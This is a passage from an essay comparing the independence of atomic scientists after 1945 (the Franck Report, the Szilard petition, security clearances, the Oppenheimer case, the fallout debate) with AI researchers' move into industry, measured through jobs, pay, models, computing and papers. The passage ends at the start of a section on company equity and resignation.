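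On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton reported this to the Chicago laboratory, where seven scientists formed a committee under Franck. Its members included Szilard, Rabinowitch, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physician J. J. Nickson.

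Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was so large that it must have some uranium. A bigger American arsenal would not bring safety either, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Only international agreement could still offer protection, and it required trust. A country that had built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The committee therefore urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

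The committee did not rule out using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. It also gave officials who thought an international agreement was hopeless a reason to postpone even the demonstration. Other countries would start racing in earnest once they knew the bomb worked, so waiting would let the United States build up its lead.

The committee's technical forecast was good. It thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The case for delay was weaker than the committee knew, since Soviet spies had already passed details of the project to Moscow.

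Only six copies of the Franck Report existed, each stamped SECRET with a warning about the Espionage Act. Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June, failed to see Stimson, and left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had neglected the lives the bomb might save by ending the war. Four days later the Scientific Panel, on which Compton also sat, told the government that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Historians do not know whether Stimson read the report.

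The Bulletin first published the Franck Report in May 1946. Rabinowitch had asked the Army to declassify it that January, during the campaign for the McMahon bill, and the officer who forwarded the request guessed that the scientists wanted to prove they had seen the political problems before the bombs fell. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, the Army, whose plans the committee had opposed, agreed but required eight changes. One hid a technical hint by changing "a million times more destructive" to a thousand. But the censors also cut purely political passages, such as the warning that a surprise attack could destroy the chances of an agreement. They blotted out one sentence so thoroughly that nobody could read it until Wellerstein examined an original copy in 2014. As far as he could make out, the committee had feared that other nations would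 "regard us as a nascent Germany".

### The Szilard petition

Szilard also wanted the scientists to object on moral grounds. In early July 1945 he drafted a petition to President Truman and sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that project scientists who kept silent would have less excuse. One copy went to the physicist Edward Teller at Los Alamos. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), Szilard described the petition as resting on "purely moral considerations". Teller declined to sign, and Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate there.

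In the first draft of his petition, Szilard asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. He softened the request after colleagues criticised it. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the final version of 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then.

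Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed Szilard's petition, including Szilard. Higher totals include signatures from separate petitions at Oak Ridge. A few signers were senior, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology division, but at least twenty were junior scientists or research assistants, and two were soldiers assigned to the laboratory. Ralph Lapp, who later wrote about fallout for the Bulletin, also signed. Szilard and Nickson were the only members of Franck's seven-person committee who signed.

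The signers were a minority even at Chicago, where doubts about the bomb were probably strongest. In July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the new weapon. The largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though the wording left it unclear whether the demonstration would kill people. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, and 15% wanted whatever use would end the war fastest. Only 13% preferred not to use the bomb in the war at all. Garisto notes that, with some exceptions, the atomic scientists at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

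Szilard handed the petition to Compton, who sent it up through the Army. General Groves held it until 1 August, and it was then filed in Stimson's office while Truman was still abroad. After the war Szilard tried to publish it, but the Army classified it as secret and warned him not to. It remained secret for more than a decade.

Groves looked for a way to punish Szilard. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had revealed classified information to the British, which might have exposed him to prosecution, but he found nothing. The petition's other signers had less fame to protect them. Two later lists in the Army's files label them "Important" or "Not Important" and show when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate.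 This is plausible, but thousands of people left the project after the war, so the departure dates alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

### Back at the universities

Six days after Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the physics and engineering behind the bomb. Project scientists could now discuss a good deal without breaking the law. In October, David Hill and John Simpson, who had signed the July petition to the President, joined Rabinowitch in writing an article for Life magazine, which had millions of readers. The historian Jessica Wang (2016), in *A State of Rumor*, cites the article among the scientists' attacks on the idea of a single atomic secret.

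Many scientists also went back to universities, where tenure protected senior professors from dismissal except for serious cause. The scientists' prestige had never been higher. Firms such as DuPont had built and run the bomb project's plants, but professors' salaries did not rise with bomb production. A few physicists did have money at stake in patents. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for the rights to a method of slowing neutrons that Fermi and his colleagues had discovered in Rome in the 1930s. But the payment was for past work and, unlike company shares, gave them no reason to want more bombs.

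These protections were uneven. Most of the movement's activists were too young to have tenure, and some still worked in the project's laboratories, which the Army controlled until the Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. The job market probably protected them better than tenure did. According to the historian David Kaiser (2020), the number of new physics doctorates grew about twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined. Universities were competing for physicists, so a young activist who upset one employer had a good chance of finding another.

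### What the scientists wanted for themselves

The atomic scientists did not profit directly from the bomb, but they had interests of their own. Many thought the May-Johnson bill threatened their whole discipline. They presented research freedom and public safety as one cause. *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists* describes a preliminary statement from 1945 in which they argued that continued secrecy would damage research and lead to an arms race by pushing other countries to hide their own atomic work.

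The scientists also wanted funding for their research. Franck and colleagues recommended delaying a demonstration if "ample support" for research could continue in the meantime. They conceded that delay might be a mistake if the government would not fund the research without a demonstration. This was a reasonable point about keeping the American lead, but any scientist would also want such funding for his own field.

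Guilt and status are harder to assess. Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin". In 1965, in remarks Drueding quotes, he explained that he had meant the sin of pride, of thinking they knew what was good for humanity. Guilt could have made some of them exaggerate the danger, and status could have tempted them to speak beyond their expertise, since the bomb had turned an obscure profession into a national elite whose opinions politicians wanted to hear.

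These interests weaken some of the scientists' claims more than others. A physicist who wants an open laboratory will object to secrecy whether or not it causes arms races, so his objection is weak evidence that it does. International control, however, could have hurt the physicists' own interests. One of the systems Franck's committee proposed would have rationed uranium ore so tightly that nuclear power, the most promising peaceful use of their field, would have been impossible. The committee acknowledged this and still offered the plan. Self-interest explains this proposal much less well than it explains the campaign against the May-Johnson bill.

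### Military money

The most cited figures on who paid for physics come from the historian Paul Forman. As Kaiser reports them, funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in the fifteen years starting just before the war. In 1949, defence-related agencies provided 96% of the money for academic research. In 1954 they provided 98%, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

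These percentages depend on counting the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency. It was legally civilian, but it built the country's nuclear weapons. The figures describe research money, so they do not mean that the military paid 98% of a professor's salary. A physicist who lost a defence grant could keep his post but might lose his equipment and assistants, and with them most of his research.

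By 1953 the Commission's physics programme supported more than 400 scientists at its own sites and more than 900 scientists and graduate students elsewhere, through 63 projects at 41 institutions, according to Physics Today. Even excluding money for the big accelerators, the largest university departments received 54% of federal funding for unclassified physics research in the year to June 1953, according to figures the magazine published in 1954. The departments with the best-known physicists therefore had a lot of federal funding to lose.

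Historians disagree about how military funding affected physicists' independence. Zuoyue Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* contrasts Forman, who thought physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy", with Daniel Kevles, who found that most of them welcomed the military's support and were content to serve national security. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agrees that defence-related agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957.

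If Kevles is right, few physicists had to suppress their opinions for a grant, because they largely shared their sponsors' outlook. That would make their agreement sincere but not independent. But the money did not guarantee agreement. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower's science advisers, who came from this same community, supported a nuclear test ban, which annoyed Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman.

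### Security clearances

Under the Atomic Energy Act, scientists needed an FBI investigation before they could see restricted information. The FBI gathered the evidence, often from informants it did not name, and the Atomic Energy Commission decided whether to grant clearance. Drueding reports that from 1947, scientists who had supported the movement or other left-wing causes found it increasingly difficult to get clearance. David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, had himself proposed international control of atomic energy, and he complained in his diary that investigators solemnly recorded a scientist's support for it as "derogatory information".

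The physicist Robert Vought's case shows how easily open scientific work could raise suspicion. In 1945 he joined a seminar at the University of Pennsylvania that worked out nuclear physics from unclassified sources. The seminar was not among the charges at his clearance hearing in 1948, but Wang notes that it took up a significant part of the discussion. The Commission cleared him in February 1949, but by then he had accepted a job elsewhere.

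In 1949 Congress required FBI checks on students with Atomic Energy Commission fellowships, even those doing unclassified research. Universities did not always protect their staff. Princeton suspended the physicist David Bohm after prosecutors charged him with contempt of Congress for refusing to answer questions about communism. A court acquitted him in 1951, but Princeton did not renew his contract.

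The government was still censoring scientists in 1950, when Hans Bethe wrote an article for Scientific American opposing the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission objected to some of the technical content and had about 3,000 printed copies destroyed, although Bethe maintained that the information was already public. The magazine then ran a shortened version that kept his argument against the weapon but left out some of the physics behind it.

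### Condon and Oppenheimer

By 1948 Condon, the former adviser to McMahon's committee, was director of the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. That March a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", mostly because of the people he knew, and published the accusation before giving him a hearing. The Commission reviewed his file and cleared him in July, but the accusations continued. He left government for the glass company Corning in 1951, and left Corning after officials suspended his newly granted clearance in 1954. Nobody ever proved him disloyal. He kept speaking and later found a university post, but he had spent much of his time defending himself.

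Oppenheimer had a higher position to lose. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists who secretly advised the Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the weapon to go ahead the following January. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and he asked for a hearing, which Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls a "humiliating show trial". *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* (Wellerstein, 2015) puts the redacted transcript alone at about 690,000 words.

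The hearing board considered J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result four to one, relying instead on what it called defects of character and on his past association with communists. The US energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death.

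Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during the war, so the case was not only about his opinions. But other scientists could see that a board had treated unwelcome technical advice, given in confidence at the government's request, as a reason to distrust the adviser. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was as famous as ever, but he lost access to secret information, so he could no longer check official claims about the newest weapons.

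### The Federation under suspicion

The FBI had a file on the Federation by September 1946, less than two months after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The movement had already begun to police itself. That summer the National Committee on Atomic Information, its educational arm, fired its head, Daniel Melcher. Its executive committee denied a political motive, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove possible communist influence. Members were later told in internal memos to separate scientific facts from political opinions in their statements. This was good for listeners, but it also retreated from the movement's earlier claim to speak on policy.

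Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, the standard history of this period, traces how scientists resisted these pressures and eventually accommodated themselves to the state. The Federation helped people with clearance cases and pressed officials for fairer procedures, often in private. Wang also stresses that scientists were deeply divided about the Cold War, so not everyone who stopped campaigning did so out of fear. Some had changed their minds about the Soviet Union, especially after it rejected international control and tested a bomb.

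The atomic scientists could still protest effectively when their profession was under attack. In March 1953 the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, removed Condon's successor at the Bureau of Standards, Allen Astin, whose staff had found that a commercial battery additive did not work. Physics Today's *Political currents* describes a rapid campaign by scientific societies, including the Federation. Weeks eventually kept Astin on, but no such campaign saved Oppenheimer a year later. In Astin's case, the physicists knew the technical evidence and could discuss it freely because it concerned car batteries.

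### Pauling and Teller on fallout

In the late 1950s, two famous scientists, Linus Pauling and Edward Teller, publicly disagreed about the danger of fallout from nuclear tests. They debated on television in San Francisco in February 1958. Pauling was a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had turned down a post at Los Alamos during the war. Teller had helped found the Livermore weapons laboratory in California in 1952.

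Pauling argued that fallout would cause very large numbers of birth defects and cancers worldwide over many generations. Teller argued that the risk to any one person was tiny, comparable to being an ounce overweight, and that the country needed tests to develop better weapons, including "clean" ones with little fallout. Their claims about risk could both be true. If fallout gave each person an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying, no one would notice the added risk, but it would cause 29,000 deaths among the 2.9 billion people then alive.

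The scientific dispute was about whether very small doses of radiation do any harm. Pauling assumed that harm falls in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero. Teller thought small doses might be harmless or even beneficial. In 1956 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that any amount of radiation could cause some genetic damage, which supported Pauling's approach. But his totals also depended on numbers that nobody knew well.

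Teller had a clear stake in continued testing because of his position at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons with the Commission's money and whose work a test ban would have restricted. In June 1957 he and two colleagues told President Eisenhower that further testing could produce bombs almost free of fallout. However, Teller had been promoting the hydrogen bomb since 1942, so his convictions were at least as much a reason for his work at Livermore as a result of it. Speaking out had also damaged his standing with other physicists, many of whom shunned him after he testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, but he kept his standing with the government.

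Pauling had a tenured post and did not need the Commission's approval, but the government penalized him in other ways. In 1952 the State Department refused him a passport. In 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and later that year he gave up the chairmanship of Caltech's chemistry division under pressure from his superiors. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name those who had helped collect the signatures, and he refused, at the risk of prison. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963 and left Caltech soon afterwards.

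A listener could reasonably have judged Pauling more independent than Teller, but Pauling was not neutral either, because he had staked his reputation on ending the tests. Researchers without a security clearance could at least check both men's claims about fallout by measuring it in soil, milk and bones. The public had to trust Teller, or others with access to secret designs, on his claim that clean bombs were within reach.

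### The four tests in 1945, 1946 and 1954

In 1946 the scientists' wartime knowledge was still fresh, and they were free to use much of it in public. By 1954 scientists needed clearance to learn about the latest weapons, and those who had it could say little about them. Scientists outside the secret programme could speak more freely but knew less.

| | Wartime, to August 1945 | 1946 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
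| Knowledge | Very good on the bomb, though often limited to one part of the project | Very good, and still current | Good on general physics; only cleared scientists knew the latest weapons |
| Stake | Army pay and loyalty to the project; no shares in a bomb-maker | Research freedom, funding and status; still no shares | Research budgets that came almost entirely from defence-related agencies |
| Freedom | Secret appeals to officials only | Wide, within secrecy law | Tenure protected some; critics risked clearances, passports and jobs |
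| Checking | None outside the project | Basic physics open to check; forecasts and bomb designs not | Outsiders could measure fallout; weapon designs remained secret |

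## How much of AI research companies now hold

Many of the atomic scientists went back to universities after the war, whereas AI researchers have moved from universities into companies. Whether industry dominates AI research depends on the measure. Companies employ most of the researchers, train nearly all the leading models and own most of the computers, but universities still write most of the papers.

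### New PhDs

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) gives the best-known figures: 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Figures of this kind come from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, most recently the *Taulbee Survey 2025*.

Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* leaves out departments that did not reply to the survey and graduates who did not take a job in academia, government or industry. Response rates have ranged from 61% to 83% since 2004, so part of any year's change may come from a different set of departments replying.

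The latest figures show a reversal, with industry's share of new AI PhDs falling from 77% in 2022 to 62.75% in 2024 and academia's reaching 31.59%. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, as cited in Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026). The report wrongly states that the share going to industry "has stayed flat". The number going to industry stayed flat, while the total number of new AI PhDs rose 22%. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and industry took about 77 of them in both years.

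Boston suggests that universities may be regaining some of their appeal. Alternatively, companies may have stopped hiring more new graduates while departments kept producing them. Two years of data are too little to tell which explanation is right, and some academic jobs may be temporary posts that people later leave for companies. The Computing Research Association found that, in computing as a whole, industry was still the top destination for new PhDs in 2025.

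### The study of 42,000 researchers

Surveys of new graduates miss later job changes. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They used authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific papers, to find the same people in the US Census Bureau's employment records, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs and give each person's quarterly pay. They found a match for 63% of the paper-author pairs. The method's great advantage is that researchers who stop publishing stay in the data.

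By this count, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. An AI researcher here is anyone who has published most often in AI or one of six related fields, which include data science and mathematical optimisation. Industry means every employer other than a university, college or business school, so a statistician at a hospital or bank counts. The share at frontier AI companies is therefore much smaller than 68%.

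Some famous professors led the move from universities to companies. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up from his Toronto laboratory and joined the company with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud, and Yann LeCun went part-time at New York University to run AI research at what is now Meta.

Most of the researchers who leave academia for industry are younger and less well known. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later, so a sizeable minority returned to academia.

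After 2017, young researchers increasingly moved to incumbents, which Akcigit and colleagues define as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. They link this shift to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which gives an advantage to firms with large amounts of data and computing power. The age rule may also explain part of the rise, since Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 during this period. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as incumbents.

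### Pay

The earnings threshold for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, the threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, an increase of roughly 400%. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%.

These amounts include vested shares and exercised options, but not unexercised options or any later rise in share value. Akcigit and colleagues think the figures probably understate what top researchers in industry earn.

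The pay gap is smaller for the average researcher. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, and women $113,000 and $77,000. Doctoral students and part-time teachers pull down the university averages. Comparing people who moved to industry with people who moved between universities gives a better idea of what an individual gives up by staying. Three years after the move, those in industry earned 63% more, after accounting for the pay difference between the two groups beforehand. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

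An AI researcher who wants to keep the independence of a university post therefore has to give up more income than most other scientists do. Some keep the post and take company money as well. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and second jobs in industry provided 7.6% of academic AI researchers' earnings in the later period, up from 6.3%. Both shares are undercounts, because the employment records omit most consulting fees.

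### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also compared what people produced before and after changing jobs. They matched these people by field, age and year with academics who had moved to another university, rather than with everyone who stayed, because people who change jobs differ from people who don't. They followed both groups from three years before the move to three years after.

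Three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, or about a third. They received more than six times as many patents, but their chance of receiving any rose by only six percentage points, so a few prolific inventors must account for much of the increase.

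The two groups had followed similar paths before the move, which makes it more likely that the new job caused the change. But some researchers may have chosen industry because they were tired of writing papers. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, so the results don't measure how much people publish after joining a frontier company today.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar loss in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Companies therefore recruit people partly for their published work, and those people then publish less. They estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year as a result, along with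 2,000 in other areas of computer science. The missing AI papers would equal less than half a percent of the roughly 258,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, but they would have come from unusually successful authors.

### The leading models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains the main public list of notable AI models. In its data for 2025, which Stanford HAI uses, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models (91.6%) on their own. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, one from a university alone, and two from other developers. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

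Klyman and Piliero cited a corresponding count of 51 for companies in 2023. The two counts are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list.

Companies had come to dominate the largest models earlier. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's share of the biggest models, measured by parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Eastwood, in *Study*, an MIT Sloan article about their work, adds that industry's models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Companies also accounted for 91% of the leading results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

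Nobody can now extend the series on model size with confidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably more because of the missing figures than because growth has stopped. Researchers can still estimate the computing used to train a model from the hardware and training time, or more roughly from the model's test scores. By those estimates, the models that used the most computing all came from industry.

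### The computers

Global AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, reaching the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. Nvidia designed the chips that provided more than 60% of this capacity, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest. Nvidia sells most of its chips to others, so this share does not show how much capacity it controls. Stanford HAI also takes these figures from Epoch AI.

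Ownership of computing power is harder to establish. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that companies' share of the total performance in their dataset of large AI chip clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and would not include any secret government clusters. The shift towards companies is hardly in doubt, though, since Stanford HAI attributes the recent growth to the large cloud companies' data centres.

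Eastwood reports that US government agencies other than the Department of Defense provided $1.5 billion for academic AI research in 2021. Google had spent the same amount on one subsidiary, DeepMind, in 2019. American physicists in the 1950s depended on the government for accelerators, but it put many of them at universities or in laboratories that academics could use. Companies have no similar obligation to share their computers.

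### Published papers

Universities still publish far more AI papers than companies do. Of the English-language computer science publications on AI from 2024 that Stanford HAI could match to an institution, 68.1% came from academia, 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from industry and 4.6% from non-profits.

Universities also produce most of the highly cited papers, so a large number of minor papers does not explain their lead. The number of papers from industry alone among each year's 100 most-cited AI publications fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. But those six exclude papers that company researchers wrote with academics. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 for 2024, as many as Stanford, and Microsoft contributed to five. The 2024 ranking may change as newer papers collect citations.

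AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and companies' presence there has grown. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. This measure can overstate industry's contribution, since it includes a paper written by one company employee and ten professors.

Conference papers can take months to appear, so many researchers first post their work on arXiv, a free online archive of papers that have not yet gone through peer review. In February 2026, Maganur and Kejriwal published a study of about 127,000 papers posted in its artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by the authors' institutions. The model was right 93% of the time on a test set of 100 papers they had checked by hand.

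For about a third of the papers, neither the listed institutions nor the email addresses settled the matter. Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of these from each year and divided the rest in the same proportions. After this adjustment the figures are:

- In 2021, 64% of the papers came from academia alone, 9% from industry alone and 27% from both together.
- In 2025, 64% came from academia alone, 9% from industry alone and 28% from both together.

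The number of papers more than tripled, but companies had a part in about 36% of them in both years. Because samples of 50 are small, sampling error alone could move the joint share for 2025 by almost five percentage points in either direction, which could hide a modest rise or fall. The figures do rule out a rise in the companies' share of papers after ChatGPT as large as their advance in models.

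### How often the two sides write together

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether company and university researchers work together as often as one would expect. More authors on a paper make it more likely that both sectors appear by chance, so they calculated how many joint papers there would be if authors teamed up at random. Let *a* be the share of all authors who are academics and *c* the share who work for companies. The chance that a paper with *k* authors includes both is

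1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* − (1 − *c*)^*k* + (1 − *a* − *c*)^*k*.

If 80% of authors are academics, 20% work for companies, and they mix at random, a five-author paper has about a 67% chance of including both. Dividing the actual proportion of joint papers by the proportion expected from random mixing gives an index, where 1 means the two are equal. In most months the index was between 0.23 and 0.37, or between about 0.33 and 0.47 after the adjustment for unknown institutions.

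The divide between universities and companies seems stable, although Maganur and Kejriwal see it deepening. Scores for joint work between the two were roughly flat for five years, apart from December 2025, when the data were incomplete. In research on how people use computers, joint work became slightly more common. The low scores are weak evidence of a deepening divide, because people mostly write with nearby colleagues and almost any two groups of institutions would score below 1.

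### Why papers and models give opposite answers

A count of papers gives a small experiment the same weight as a model that cost a fortune to train. Most AI research doesn't need frontier computing, and academics have strong reasons to publish it because their jobs and promotions depend on papers. But training a leading model takes money and equipment that few universities have. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the 2023 study, contrasts this with medicine, where universities can identify a drug target cheaply and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. He argues that AI research is harder to divide this way, because adding a new ability to a system such as ChatGPT means working with the whole model.

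Companies also publish less of what they do, so paper counts underestimate their share of research. For example, universities might publish 100 papers a year and companies 50. If the companies then double their research but halve the fraction they publish, they still produce 50 papers, a third of the total, though their share of the research has grown to half.

Figures from Akcigit and colleagues fit this pattern. Industry's share of researchers rose by 20 percentage points, but its share of papers rose by only five, from 27% to 32%. These percentages imply that an industry researcher wrote about two-fifths as many papers as an academic at the start of the period and little more than a fifth as many at the end. Industry's share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%, but patents are a poor substitute for papers as a record of AI research, because a company can keep its training methods secret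 instead of patenting them.

The table collects the main measures. Each has its own definition of industry, so comparisons down a column are only rough.

| What is counted | Start value | Latest value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking jobs in industry, US and Canada | 21% (2004) | 62.75% (2024) | Ahmed and colleagues; Wally Boston |
| AI researchers working outside universities, US | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) | Akcigit and colleagues |
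| Gap in top 1% pay between industry and academia, US | $294,000 (2001) | $1.5 million (2021) | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Notable models from industry alone | 51 (2023) | 87 of 95 (2025) | Klyman and Piliero; Stanford HAI |
| Largest models from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Performance of known AI clusters that companies own | 40% (2019) | 80% (2025) | Pilz and colleagues |
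| Papers at leading conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | Ahmed and colleagues |
| arXiv AI papers with an industry author, adjusted | 36% (2021) | 36% (2025) | Maganur and Kejriwal |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, industry alone | 17 (2021) | 6 (2024) | Stanford HAI |

### How the rules affect the result

Epoch AI's figures depend on who counts as a developer. It labels a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of the authors come from companies and at least 30% from universities, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. It would credit a model by eight company engineers and two professors to industry alone, because only 20% of the authors are academics. Maganur and Kejriwal would call a paper by the same ten people joint work, because they require only one institution of each kind.

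The 30% rule can also hide company partners in a mostly academic team. But leading models often have very long author lists, and a few professors make up well under 30% of such a list. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the notable models of 2025 and the University of Illinois to three, though only one model on the list counted as purely academic. Some university researchers are therefore closer to the leading models than the 91.6% figure suggests.

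The definition of "notable" also favours companies. A model qualifies if it improved on the best previous results, was highly cited, had historical significance, had more than a million monthly users, or cost more than a million dollars to train. Companies meet the last two conditions far more easily than universities, whatever the model's scientific value.

The categories can be arbitrary, and government laboratories are an example. Akcigit and colleagues would probably count an AI researcher at Los Alamos, which a contractor runs for the US government, as working in industry, because the employer is not a university. Maganur and Kejriwal put national laboratories under academia, and Stanford HAI has a separate category for government.

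These rules are unlikely to overturn the main result on models. Even if every collaboration and every model from another developer counted as academic, companies would still have produced 87 of the 95 models.

### Differences between countries

Most of the figures on jobs and pay cover only the United States, or the United States and Canada, so they do not show whether Chinese or European researchers have moved to companies at the same rate.

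In 2024 companies produced about a quarter of American AI publications and 18% of Chinese ones. Government institutions produced a quarter of China's, so a Chinese paper from outside the universities is more likely than not to come from the state. A Chinese researcher who avoids working for a company may still have an employer with a strong interest in what he says.

Most leading models come from the United States and China. A Stanford HAI chapter counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe. The web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), instead gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. A European government that wants advice from people who have built a frontier model will mostly have to ask employees of American or Chinese companies.

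Outsiders can still build capable models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Stanford HAI describes the two as comparable on several benchmarks. In its chart of results on a 2025 mathematics contest, however, OLMo 3 scored 78.1% and four company models scored between 91% and 96%. The gap is small enough that OLMo's makers know a great deal about how such systems work, but they have no direct experience of the most capable ones.

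## Company shares and the cost of resigning

A researcher who resigns from a frontier AI company may lose millions of dollars in promised shares as well as her salary, and the shares she keeps could lose value if people act on her warning. The atomic scientists held no shares in a bomb-maker, so a physicist who quit in 1946 gave up a salary and a laboratory.

### From grant to sale

Companies grant equity in two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed at the time of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions. The options Anthropic had granted its early staff by the end of 2023 let them buy shares at an average price of 52 cents, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Someone with 10,000 of these options could have paid $5,200 for shares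 worth $830,000 at the November 2026 listing price.

A new employee usually has to stay for a minimum period, known as a cliff, before any equity vests. The rest of the grant then vests in instalments. Anthropic's cliff is six months. OpenAI had the same rule but told staff in December 2025 that it was dropping it. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units vest over four years, but vesting also required the company's stock market registration to take effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Until then, even people who had worked there for years received no shares from these units.

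Employees of a private company cannot easily sell even their vested shares. The company occasionally arranges a sale, often called a tender offer, and decides who may take part and how much they may sell. In May 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Vested equity can also be at risk, as Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 dispute with OpenAI showed.

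Once a company is publicly listed, anyone can buy and sell its shares. Existing holders normally have to agree not to sell for a fixed period, called a lock-up, because a rush of sales would push the price down.

### Anthropic goes public

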